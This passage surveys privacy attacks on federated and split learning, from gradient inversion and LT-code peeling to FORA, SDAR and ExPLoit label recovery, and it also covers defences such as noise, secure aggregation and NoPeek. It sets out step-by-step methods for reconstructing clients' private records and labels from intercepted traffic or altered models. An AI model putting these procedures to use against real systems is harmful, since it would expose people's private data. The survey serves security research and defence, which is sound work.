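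Larger batches weaken gradient matching because there are more unknowns to find and the order of the records does not affect their average gradient. A batch of eight has 8! = 40,320 equally good orderings, which pull the search in different directions. Zhu and colleagues partly solved this by adjusting one record at a time, but their attack still worked only for batches of up to eight images of at most 64 × 64 pixels. Later methods add assumptions about what real images look like. According to Diana and colleagues, the quality of the recovered images still drops sharply for batches of more than 256 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

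Reconstruction is also harder when a client takes several training steps before sending an update. A client with 1,280 records that trains in batches of 32 and goes through its data five times takes 200 steps, and an eavesdropper gets only their combined result. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that this makes it hard to isolate one record's contribution. Most of the strongest reconstruction results therefore come from *FedSGD*, the version of federated learning in which a client takes a single step per round and returns the gradient.

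### What an eavesdropper needs besides the gradient

Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker is the parameter server or, in all-reduce training, a neighbouring worker. Such an attacker already has the model and its weights, as every participant does. An eavesdropper, however, has to capture the weights from the server's broadcast. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* notes that reading traffic on an unencrypted link takes little more than a packet-capture tool.

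The attacker must also know or guess the architecture, the loss function and the batch size. The shapes of the weight arrays reveal much of the architecture, and anyone who can enrol as a client can learn the rest. Gradient matching therefore requires no information that only the server has. It is harder against ring all-reduce because the attacker has to tap both the incoming and outgoing links of a worker.

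### Taking a batch apart

The division method can recover a record only if some first-layer neuron fires for that record alone. A neuron fires when w·x + b is above zero, so its boundary is a flat surface that divides the input space in two. The method cannot recover a record that lies inside the convex hull of the others, because no flat surface separates it from them.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, got past this limit by removing each record once they had recovered it. They borrowed the idea from Luby transform codes, which rebuild lost data in a similar way. The attack has four steps:

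1. For every first-layer neuron, the attacker divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get a candidate record.
2. It runs each candidate through the model and tries every label. A real record reproduces the captured bias gradient for one label, while a mixture of records matches none.
3. It computes the gradient that the confirmed records would have produced and subtracts it from the captured one.
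4. It starts again, since some neurons that had responded to two records now have only one left.

In the earlier example, suppose a different neuron responds only to (2, 3), so the attacker can recover that record from it. The attacker then subtracts the record's share, (1.0, 1.5) and 0.5, from the mixed neuron's gradients. This leaves (−1.2, −0.3) and −0.3, and dividing the first by the second gives the other record, (4, 1).

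The attacker in the tests is a server. In the passive version, it sends an unaltered model and reads one FedSGD gradient. The model had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and the attack recovered these shares of each batch:

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
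| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 100% | 72.2% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (phone motion sensors) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 67.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi summarise the passive results as 94–100% recovery for batches of up to 128, but that is true only of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Recovery falls steeply at 256 because the process stops as soon as no neuron responds to exactly one remaining record. In one batch of 256, the attack recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, 61 in all, before it stopped. It finds unusual records first, such as very dark photographs, so people whose data differ most from everyone else's are the most exposed.

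An eavesdropper who reads both directions could run the passive attack, since steps 2 and 3 need only the weights that the server sends. However, the tests used randomly initialised weights, as in the first round of training, and 64-bit arithmetic. Training systems often send 32-bit or 16-bit numbers, and the rounding errors could build up as the attacker subtracts one record after another. The first layer must also be fully connected, which is common in models for tabular data but unusual in image classifiers. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave convolutional first layers and multiple local steps to future work.

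### Altering the model to extract more

A malicious server can make the training data easier to recover by sending the client a model designed to keep individual records separate in the gradients it returns. In an earlier attack of this kind, Boenisch and colleagues recovered about half of a batch of 100 records in one round.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi change the first layer's biases so that some neurons fire for one record, others for two or three, and so on, in proportions that let the peeling continue. When the server set the biases using one batch of similar data, the attack recovered 98.7% of CIFAR-10 batches of 350 and all of the HARUS batches of 512. Without such data, it recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300.

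The verifiable attack in *No More Guessing* needs more rounds, but it requires only the range of each feature, not similar data. The server gives every first-layer neuron the same weights and a different bias, so the neurons' boundaries are parallel and cut the data into slices. Each neuron responds to the same records as the one before it, plus those in the slice between them. The server also sets the later layers so that each neuron has a fixed, known influence on the output. After correcting for that influence, it can subtract one neuron's gradient from the next neuron's, which leaves only the contribution of the records in the slice. If the slice holds one record, the division from the opening example recovers it.

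The server still has to find out whether a slice holds one record or several. In the next round it cuts the slice again and gives the last layer new random weights, which changes how much each record contributes to the gradient. If every new slice holds at most one record, the old slice's gradient is still a combination of the new ones, but if two records share a new slice, their proportions have changed and it no longer is. The test assumes that the records in a slice are linearly independent. It is particularly useful for tables of data, where a wrong reconstruction can look like an ordinary row.

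Diana and colleagues tested the attack on a client with 2,048 US census records. The attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, with no false ones, and could confirm them in the twelfth. Their previous method needed 20 rounds even with the ideal setting for when to stop searching. After four rounds, that method had found nearly 1,000 real records but also about 430 false ones that an attacker could not have told apart from the real ones.

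The client in this test used its entire dataset in every round, so the server could search the same records 11 times. A client that draws a new batch each round would disrupt the search. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also point out that attacks over many rounds do not work on phones that may take part only once.

In both 2026 papers, the tested attacker is the server. A channel attacker would have to replace the broadcast model with a forged one on its way to the client, then read the reply. It could compute the altered weights itself, but the client would reject them if the link were authenticated. The peeling attack requires one forged broadcast, while the verifiable attack requires at least 11 to the same client. Robust aggregation would not prevent the leak, because the attacker copies the reply before the server decides whether to use it.

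### Can clients detect an altered model?

Wang and Li argue that no attack of this kind can be both highly effective and hard to detect. Attacks that insert an extra layer at the front of the network usually fail straight away, because common software either reports an error or ignores weights for layers missing from the client's copy. Others set existing weights by hand, which leaves obvious patterns. The hardest to detect is SEER, a 2024 attack in which the server uses ordinary gradient descent to train the altered weights together with a secret decoder.

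One existing check, D-SNR, divides the size of the largest single-record gradient in a layer by the sum of the sizes of the others, and treats a result above 1 as suspicious. Four gradients of sizes 9, 1, 1 and 1 would score 3. This catches a model that amplifies a single record, but Wang and Li found that it missed an attack that separates many records at once. The average score was 0.0183 before the alteration and 0.0181 after. The 2026 attacks also separate many records, so D-SNR might well miss them too.

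Wang and Li propose a short warm-up before each round of local training. The client runs five training steps on 128 of its records, which takes less than a second, and tracks the average, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target. It refuses to take part if any of these moves too far from its recent values. For an unaltered ResNet-18, the largest score stayed below 4,000 during normal training but reached almost 100 billion under one attack.

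That is a clear separation, but it covers only one attack, which D-SNR also detects. Against SEER, Wang and Li argue mainly that the attack needs batch normalisation, which many newer networks do not use, and that several local steps tend to overwrite the altered weights. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides a detection rate. The verifiable attack should be easy to spot because it gives all the first-layer neurons identical weights, but Diana and colleagues assume that clients do not check. The peeling attack is less conspicuous because it changes only the biases.

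The check works in the same way whoever altered the model, so it could also expose a forged broadcast.

### Stealing the model

Some eavesdroppers want the model instead of the data, perhaps to copy a competitor's work or prepare a poisoning attack. In *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, Maity and Chakrabarti tested how much protection a client gains by uploading only the difference between its model and the global model, when the attacker intercepts only that client's uploads.

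Eight clients trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 30 rounds, and the attacker had a 50% chance of intercepting each upload from one client. That client's own model was 55–63% accurate. The attacker's estimate of the model was about 10% accurate, no better than guessing, if it started from zero, and 20–30% accurate if it started from a real copy of the client's first model. Once training had settled, the estimate was 10–12% accurate, and intercepting every upload raised this to only about 13%.

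The attacker in this test could not see how other clients changed the global model between this client's rounds, and assumed that those changes were zero. An attacker who also reads the downlink removes this protection. An attacker near the server could do so without the downlink by averaging all the clients' differences. If the starting model were known, such as a public pretrained model, the attacker could use these averages to follow the global model through every round.

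### Inferring a private attribute

*Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (Diana, Marfoq and colleagues, 2025) includes an attacker who eavesdrops on messages between a client and the server. The attacker already knows most of each record and wants one missing field. For example, they might know people's ages, jobs, education and incomes, and want to infer their gender. For each record, they try both gender values in a captured model and keep the one with which the model better predicts the known income.

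For linear regression, the attack correctly guesses the hidden attribute in at least a fraction 1 − 4E/θ² of the records, where E is the model's mean squared error on the client's data and θ is its weight for that attribute. A guess can be wrong only if the model's error on that record is at least half of θ. If θ is 1 and E is 0.05, at least 80% of the guesses are correct. The attack therefore works best on a model that closely fits or overfits one client's data.

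An eavesdropper can use the last model that the client returned. An active attacker can get a better one by sending the client its own previous model, slightly adjusted, in place of the global one. The client then trains as if it were alone. The accuracy of the guesses was:

| Data and hidden attribute | Earlier gradient-based attack, reading only | New attack, reading only | New attack, 50 altered rounds |
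|---|---|---|---|
| Income in Louisiana, gender | 60.4% | 75.3% | 94.3% |
| Income across the US, gender | 55.0% | 55.8% | 78.1% |
| Medical charges, smoking | 87.3% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

The passive attack achieved little on the national data, where guessing would be right about half the time. The Louisiana result is partly due to how Diana, Marfoq and colleagues divided the data, which strengthened the link between gender and income within each client. When they divided the data evenly, the passive attack did slightly worse than the earlier method.

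Taking several local steps protects against gradient matching but not against the new passive attack. With five passes through the data per round, the earlier attack, which compares gradients, did no better than guessing, while the passive attack was about as accurate as before. More local training makes the model fit the client's data more closely, which helps the attacker.

A channel attacker could also use the active version, since it needs only models that the client has sent. The main obstacle is timing, because Diana, Marfoq and colleagues ran the altered rounds after normal training had finished. A channel attacker would have to keep posing as the server after that point or start the altered rounds earlier. The altered rounds need not be consecutive.

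### Adding noise and hiding individual updates

Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of changing a gradient before the client sends it:

| Change | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Stops their attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.1% | No |
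| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Setting more than about 20% of the gradient's values to zero, starting with the smallest, also stopped the attack. Earlier work had removed over 99% of the values without losing accuracy, which suggested that this defence would not reduce accuracy either. However, it protects only against gradient matching. If a neuron responds to only one record and its bias gradient has not been set to zero, an attacker can still recover parts of that record by dividing the neuron's remaining weight gradients by its bias gradient.

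Zhu and colleagues did not calibrate their noise to a differential-privacy guarantee, and the tests that use calibrated noise are not very informative. Maity and Chakrabarti used ε = 100 because stricter settings badly reduced accuracy. At that value, the formal guarantee allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e^100, which is almost no guarantee. The noise still helped in practice, since the attacker's reconstructed images contained less detail than those from noise-free differences. Diana, Marfoq and colleagues found that their attack still beat earlier ones in most cases under differential privacy, but this comparison does not measure how much privacy the noise gave. Wang and Li cite work in which SEER got past differential privacy. Noise would probably weaken the two 2026 inversion attacks more, because they rely on exact arithmetic, but Diana, Xu and colleagues leave that test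 to future work.

Secure aggregation protects individual updates more directly, because an eavesdropper captures only masked updates. In plain federated averaging, the attacker can still learn the average update by subtracting one broadcast of the global model from the next, because the model changes by that average in each round. But if 100 clients each contribute 64 records, the average covers 6,400 records, far more than the passive attacks above can separate.

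A malicious server can isolate part of a target client's update within the sum. For example, it could send every other client a model whose first-layer neurons never fire. Those clients' first-layer gradients would be zero, so that part of the sum would come from the target alone. To do the same, a channel attacker would have to forge the broadcast to every other client. Secure aggregation also makes training less robust, as Diana, Marfoq and colleagues point out, because a server that cannot inspect individual updates cannot find and remove harmful ones.

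*Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) combines the two defences and includes an eavesdropper in its threat model. Each client adds noise to its gradient, converts the result to whole numbers and splits every number into random shares, one for each of several intermediate servers. To split 7 among three servers using arithmetic modulo 11, a client could send 4, 9 and 5, which add up to 18, or 7 modulo 11. Someone who sees only two of the shares learns nothing about the third or the total. Each intermediate server adds up the shares it receives from all the clients, and the main server combines these sums.

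The scheme relies on this splitting, instead of encryption, to keep messages secret, and Wei and colleagues assume that the eavesdropper cannot observe all the links that carry shares. This assumption is reasonable if the eavesdropper taps one intermediate server's connection. It is much weaker if the eavesdropper is on the client's own Wi-Fi or router, because all the client's shares leave through it. Such an attacker can add the shares up and recover the noisy gradient, so only the noise still protects the client.

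That protection weakens with every round. Wei and colleagues calculate that a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 per round grows to about 24 over 1,000 rounds, or to 100 if the losses from each round are simply added together. They also assume authenticated channels and do not consider forged, replayed or dropped messages. The design needs authentication because random shares, like masks, do not stop an attacker from altering the total. Authentication does not prevent message loss, however. The main server needs the sum from every intermediate server, so an attacker who cannot read any messages could still stop a round by blocking one of those sums.

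## From 2019: recovering inputs and labels from intercepted split-learning messages

In each split-learning training step, the client sends one row of activations for every record, and the server returns one row of gradients for every record. An eavesdropper who captures both messages therefore gets a separate pair for each record, whereas a federated client's update mixes the gradients of many records, which the eavesdropper must first separate. The activations may reveal a record's input, and the gradients may reveal its label.

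The division method for federated gradients doesn't work in split learning, because the client computes the gradients of its own weights and never sends them. The attacker has to work backwards through the client's layers instead.

### When the attacker knows the client's weights

Suppose the client's part of the model has two neurons that compute z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. An eavesdropper who knows these equations and captures z = (5, −1) can add them to get 2x₁ = 4, so x = (2, 3). If the neurons use ReLU, the second value becomes 0. The eavesdropper then knows only that x₁ + x₂ = 5 and that x₁ is no larger than x₂, which fits (1, 4) as well as (2, 3). A real network discards information like this at many layers, so the eavesdropper has to look for the most plausible of the inputs that fit.

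He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, developed such attacks for finished models that a device and a server run together. An attacker who knows the weights looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖f(x′) − z‖² + λ·TV(x′).

The first term measures how far the guess's activations are from the captured ones. TV, or total variation, penalises noisy images by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. As in gradient matching, the attacker starts with an arbitrary guess and adjusts it step by step.

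This attack needs nothing from the server's half of the model. The client's weights cross the network in SplitFed and when clients take turns. An eavesdropper who reads a hand-over between two clients has the exact f that produces the next client's first batch of activations. In a system open to new participants, an attacker could enrol, receive f as a client and then tap another client's link.

### When the attacker knows only the architecture

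Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, dropped the need for weights. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol and knows the design of f, but has no data resembling the client's. It searches for the image and the weights together:

1. The attacker builds a copy of f with random weights, f̃, and starts with an arbitrary image x̃.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and adjusts x̃ to reduce the mean squared difference between f̃(x̃) and z, plus λ·TV(x̃).
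3. It keeps x̃ fixed and adjusts the weights of f̃ to reduce the same difference, without the TV term.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until they stop helping.

Adjusting the image and the weights at the same time often gave poor results. Recovering one image took one to five minutes on a personal computer.

Erdoğan and colleagues tested the attack on 50 images from each dataset. The table gives the results for trained models, with the accuracy of the finished f̃ as a replacement for f:

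| Client's layers | MNIST error | MNIST accuracy with f̃ | Fashion-MNIST error | Fashion-MNIST accuracy with f̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 97.5% | 0.084 | 86.1% |
| 2 | 0.076 | 95.7% | 0.197 | 84.3% |
| 3 | 0.065 | 93.8% | 0.177 | 81.2% |
| 4 | 0.124 | 76.3% | 0.119 | 66.2% |
| 5 | 0.095 | 65.3% | 0.167 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 0.152 | 16.1% |
| Original f | | 98% | | 88% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these datasets, a plain image in the average shade of grey has an error of about 0.095 on MNIST and 0.125 on Fashion-MNIST. Many of the reconstructions were no better by this measure. The measure can be too harsh, though, because a digit with the right shape in the wrong shade has a large error but is still readable.

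Later researchers had less success with UnSplit. Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning*, ran the published code and got good images only when the client held a single layer. In two other comparisons, which used larger networks and colour photographs, UnSplit recovered almost nothing, however many layers the client held. Many combinations of image and weights produce the same activations, and UnSplit has little information for identifying the right one.

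Even a little access to f would help an attacker more than this search. When the client holds only one layer, an attacker who could run 12 chosen images through f on MNIST, or 42 on CIFAR-10, could use one of the 2019 attacks to match UnSplit's results. A channel attacker normally can't do this, because the client chooses its own inputs.

UnSplit's image search uses only the recorded activations and the architecture, so an eavesdropper could run it unchanged. The stolen f̃ is less useful to an eavesdropper than to a server, because it can classify images only when connected to the server's layers.

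### When the attacker has similar data

Three later attacks use a collection of images similar to the client's instead of knowledge of the architecture. If the client trains on faces, for example, the collection could be public photographs of faces. The attacker trains a substitute for f and a decoder that turns the substitute's activations back into images. It can check the decoder on its own images, then apply it to the client's activations. This works only if the substitute and f represent images in the same way, and two networks trained on the same task usually don't.

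In *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023), the server trains a pseudo-client to produce activations that the server's half of the model, s, classifies correctly. Because s has learned to work with the real client's half, f, this pushes the pseudo-client's activations towards those of f. An eavesdropper doesn't have s, so it can't run PCAT on recorded traffic alone.

#### FORA: matching the activations themselves

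FORA, which *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced, doesn't use s. It compares the substitute's activations directly with the client's:

1. For each captured batch z, the attacker runs a batch of its own images x′ through the substitute f̂.
2. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to tell f̂(x′) from z.
3. It adjusts f̂ to minimise log(1 − D(f̂(x′))) + ‖φ(f̂(x′)) − φ(z)‖. The first term falls as f̂ gets better at fooling D. The second measures the distance between the two sets of activations after a group of functions, φ, has mapped them into a shared space.
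4. When training ends, it trains a decoder to recover x′ from f̂(x′).
5. It applies the decoder to the activations that the client sent in the final round of training.

The attacker in the tests is a server that knows neither the weights nor the architecture of f. For CIFAR-10, it had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, a similar collection, after the researchers had removed any overlap. For CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it had 10,000 faces from another collection, FFHQ. PCAT, in contrast, received 5% of the client's own CIFAR-10 images and 10% of its CelebA images. The scores below measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images:

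| Cut point | UnSplit, CIFAR-10 | PCAT, CIFAR-10 | FORA, CIFAR-10 | UnSplit, CelebA | PCAT, CelebA | FORA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shallowest) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| 4 (deepest) | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 |

FORA was much better than PCAT at shallow cuts, even without any of the client's images. At the deepest cut, all three attacks largely failed.

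The attacker's images don't have to match the client's closely. With only 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, the reconstructions still showed outlines and most details. When the attacker's collection had no pictures of animals, the score at the second cut point fell only from 0.830 to 0.768. The match mattered more for faces. The score rose from 0.476 to 0.777 when the attacker's images came from CelebA itself, perhaps because the other collection crops and aligns faces differently.

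FORA is the most useful of the three attacks to an eavesdropper because it needs only recorded activations and a suitable set of public images. It doesn't use labels, gradients or any part of the server's model, so it also works when the client keeps the labels. In the tests, the server trained f̂ during the real training, but an eavesdropper could record the traffic and train f̂ later.

#### SDAR: using the server's half as a guide

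Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, combined both ideas. Their attack, SDAR, has the following steps:

1. The server freezes s and trains a simulator f̃ on its own labelled images, so that s(f̃(x′)) gives the correct labels y′.
2. A discriminator tries to tell f̃(x′) from the client's activations. The simulator's loss includes a penalty whenever the discriminator succeeds.
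3. The server trains a decoder to recover x′ from f̃(x′).
4. A second discriminator tries to tell images decoded from the client's activations from real photographs, and the decoder's loss includes a similar penalty.

The researchers chose a harder target than earlier work had used. Their network, ResNet-20, is fairly narrow, so it sends fewer numbers per image, and the client held up to 15 of its 20 layers. They gave the attacker as many CIFAR-10 images as the client had, without any overlap, and measured the mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1:

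| Client's layers | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
| 11 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 13 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
| 15 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

A plain image in CIFAR-10's average colour would have an error of about 0.06, so PCAT recovered almost nothing at the deepest cut, while SDAR still produced recognisable pictures. SDAR's error at that depth rose to 0.0297 when the attacker had 5% as many images as the client, and was 0.0258 when the attacker didn't know the architecture of f.

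Removing the first discriminator raised the error at the deepest cut from 0.0212 to 0.0579, while removing the second raised it only to 0.0234. The discriminator in step 2 needs only the captured activations, so an eavesdropper might be able to use it, though Zhu, Luo and colleagues didn't test the attack without s. They argue that activations alone are often not enough in realistic settings, but they didn't compare SDAR with FORA, which would have been a good test of that claim.

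An eavesdropper might build a replacement for s, the server's layers. In vanilla split learning, the client may send its labels along with its activations, which would give the eavesdropper a labelled training set for the replacement. The returned gradients show how s responds to each record and could help correct the replacement. The SDAR experiments did not test this version, and an imperfect replacement would probably give worse images.

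Shabbir and colleagues describe property inference, in which the attacker trains a classifier to predict a sensitive attribute directly from the activations, without reconstructing the image. An eavesdropper could do this with a classifier trained on the substitute's activations, even when the cut is too deep for good reconstructions.

### Reading labels from the returned gradient

When one company holds the inputs and another holds the labels, the labels may be the more valuable secret. In online advertising, for example, the platform knows who clicked and the shop knows who bought something. The shop trains the server's half of the model and returns only gradients to the platform.

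Suppose that half is a single neuron with weights w = (2, −1), which outputs the probability p of a purchase. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the returned gradient is dL/dz = (p − y)·w, where y is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.3, the gradient is (−1.4, 0.7) for a buyer and (0.6, −0.3) for anyone else. All the gradients lie on one line, and those for buyers point in the opposite direction from the rest. An eavesdropper can therefore sort the records into two groups without knowing w, then use one record whose label is known to tell which group is the buyers.

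Gradient lengths can also reveal the labels. If about 10% of clicks lead to a purchase, an early model might predict p = 0.1 for everyone. A buyer's gradient is then −0.9w and a non-buyer's is 0.1w, so the buyer's is nine times as long. An earlier attack infers labels by setting a threshold on this length, which works only for two classes of very different sizes.

Erdoğan and colleagues tried a more general method in *UnSplit*, where a server wants labels from a client that holds only the last layer. The server makes a copy of that layer with random weights, tries every possible label and chooses the one whose gradient is closest to the one it received. They reported perfect accuracy, but their formula compares gradients with respect to the last layer's weights. In the standard protocol, the client sends only the gradient with respect to that layer's input, so neither the server nor an eavesdropper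 would receive the weight gradients that the formula requires.

#### ExPLoit

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2023), in *ExPLoit*, showed how to recover labels from deeper networks. Their attacker owns the inputs, follows the protocol and doesn't know the design of the label owner's network. It knows the number of classes and roughly what share of the records belongs to each:

1. During training, the attacker saves the activations zᵢ and returned gradient gᵢ for every record.
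2. It replaces the label owner's network with a small network of its own and gives every record an adjustable set of class probabilities, y′ᵢ.
3. It runs each zᵢ through its network to get a prediction p′ᵢ, and computes the gradient g′ᵢ that y′ᵢ would have produced.
4. It adjusts the network and all the y′ᵢ to minimise the average of ‖gᵢ − g′ᵢ‖ + λ₁·H(y′ᵢ, p′ᵢ)/H(P), plus λ₂·KL(P‖P′).

The first term makes the gradients match. The second pushes each record towards a single class that fits the prediction, using the cross-entropy between label and prediction divided by the entropy of the class shares P. The last penalises guesses whose class shares P′ differ from P.

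The table shows the share of labels that ExPLoit recovered, with and without the last term. The final column is for an earlier attack that uses activations and four labelled examples per class:

| Data | ExPLoit | Without class shares | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo (ad clicks, two classes) | 99.7% | 99.7% | not stated |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 61.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.8% | 69.8% | 75.1% |
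| CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 60.8% | 15.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 80.6% | 23.6% | 6.9% |

These are the best cases, in which the label owner's part had only two fully connected layers and training had run for several rounds. For CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 65.7% when the label owner held more of the network, and to 30.7% when the attacker used gradients from the first pass through the data. Early gradients are harder to use because the label owner's network is still changing quickly, while the attacker builds a replacement for it as if it were fixed. In the same experiments, UnSplit's method recovered 11% of the CIFAR-10 labels, about the same as guessing.

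The scores also apply only if the attacker can label each group of records correctly. If the classes are the same size, the attacker needs one known record from each class to do this.

An eavesdropper who reads both directions has the same pairs of activations and gradients as ExPLoit's attacker. It lacks the original inputs, but the attack doesn't use them. The input owner also sends an identifier with each record so the label owner can match it to a label. On an unencrypted link, the eavesdropper could therefore learn which record has which label. Someone outside the project may not know the class shares. Not knowing them would matter little for Criteo or CIFAR-10 but a great deal for Tiny ImageNet.

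U-shaped split learning may expose the labels in the same way, because an eavesdropper again captures matching pairs, here s(z) and its gradient. The client's final part is usually small, which is the easiest case for ExPLoit. A version of SDAR for this arrangement recovered about 98% of CIFAR-10 labels, but it needs the server's layers.

### Can a fully connected layer prevent reconstruction?

Semenov and colleagues argue that attackers cannot reconstruct inputs from a fully connected client network unless they already know something about the data. Their proof covers a single linear layer without an activation function.

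Take a record x = (2, 3) and a neuron with weights w = (1, 1). Its output is 2 + 3 = 5. Now rotate both by a quarter turn, to x̃ = (3, −2) and w̃ = (1, −1). The output is 3 + 2 = 5 again. The two cases also stay identical during training. If the server returns a gradient of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights change by −0.05 times the input:

- In the original case, w becomes (0.9, 0.85) and the next output is 1.8 + 2.55 = 4.35.
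- In the rotated case, w̃ becomes (0.85, −0.9) and the next output is 2.55 + 1.8 = 4.35.

Suppose a table of records X is replaced by XU and a matrix of weights W by UᵀW, where U is any orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. The activations stay the same because UUᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XU)(UᵀW) = XW. If G is the returned gradient and γ the learning rate, a training step changes the new weights to UᵀW − γ(XU)ᵀG = Uᵀ(W − γXᵀG), which is the normal result multiplied by Uᵀ. By induction, the activations are the same in every step, so an attacker who sees only those activations cannot tell X from XU.

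This is nearly the reverse of federated learning, where a fully connected first layer makes exact recovery easiest because the client sends that layer's gradients.

The proof applies to ordinary gradient descent but not exactly to Adam, a popular alternative that scales the step for each weight separately. It also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the data, which is rarely true. Ages are positive, for example, and many columns contain only 0s and 1s. Most rotations would break such patterns, so an attacker could rule those rotations out. Rotation also preserves the distances between records, so an attacker might still be able to find near-duplicates.

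For deeper networks, Semenov and colleagues prove only that the values entering a final linear layer are ambiguous in the same way. They offer the idea that such layers protect the original input as a hypothesis, which they tested on images. In the UnSplit tests, the client's part was a single fully connected layer for the first two datasets and part of an MLP-Mixer, a network built mainly from fully connected layers, for CIFAR-10. FID compares the overall statistics of real and reconstructed images, and lower values mean that they are more alike:

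| Data and network type | Reconstruction error | FID | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.27 | 394 | 98.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 261 | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.19 | 361 | 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.37 | 169 | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, MLP-Mixer | 1.398 | 423 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.056 | 455 | 93.6% |

The two measures disagree on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, Semenov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to wrong background shades in otherwise good reconstructions. The activations support the theory more clearly. With the fully connected MNIST network, the attacker's guess matched the activations to within 0.00000003, but the image was still wrong.

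Feature-space hijacking, in which a malicious server steers f with forged gradients, also failed on the fully connected networks, even though the attacker had similar images. That suggests some protection against attackers who do know something about the data. However, the main experiments didn't include FORA, PCAT or SDAR, and FORA is the obvious threat from an eavesdropper. They also omitted tabular data, for which fully connected networks are most common.

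### Defences that change what the client sends

Making activations less informative before the client sends them protects the client from both the server and an eavesdropper. The tests below all used a curious server, but the FORA results should also apply to an eavesdropper who only records the traffic.

NoPeek adds a penalty to the training loss for distance correlation, a measure of how strongly the activations depend on the inputs. The client minimises α·DCOR(x, z) + (1 − α)·L, where a larger α gives more weight to privacy. Another option is to add random noise to the activations. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also tested noise on the gradients that the client uses to update f. The table shows the model's accuracy and the structural similarity of FORA's reconstructions at the second cut point:

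| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 similarity | CelebA accuracy | CelebA similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.830 | 91.9% | 0.476 |
| NoPeek, α = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.692 | 92.0% | 0.407 |
| NoPeek, α = 0.8 | 69.7% | 0.563 | 91.9% | 0.266 |
| Gradient noise, ε = 10 | 61.9% | 0.621 | 91.4% | 0.435 |
| Activation noise, scale 1 | 74.4% | 0.640 | 92.4% | 0.311 |
| Activation noise, scale 2 | 73.1% | 0.583 | 92.4% | 0.140 |
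| Activation noise, scale 5 | 70.6% | 0.394 | not tested | not tested |

Activation noise weakened FORA more than *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* suggests when it describes these defences as having a limited effect. On CelebA, the noise cut the similarity by about 70% without reducing accuracy. However, the task was only to decide whether a person was smiling, and a harder task may tolerate less noise.

Activation noise might offer less protection over a long training run. The client sends activations for the same record in every pass through the data, each time with fresh noise. An eavesdropper who can match the messages, for example by their identifiers, could average them. Averaging 100 independent samples cuts the noise to a tenth, although the activations would also differ between passes because f changes. FORA decodes only the final set and doesn't try this.

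Gradient noise did worst because it only limits how much one record can influence the client's weights. The client still computes z directly from each record and sends it, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover the activations that FORA reads. Zhu, Luo and colleagues argue that a strict guarantee for the activations themselves would be useless, because f would have to give almost the same output for any input.

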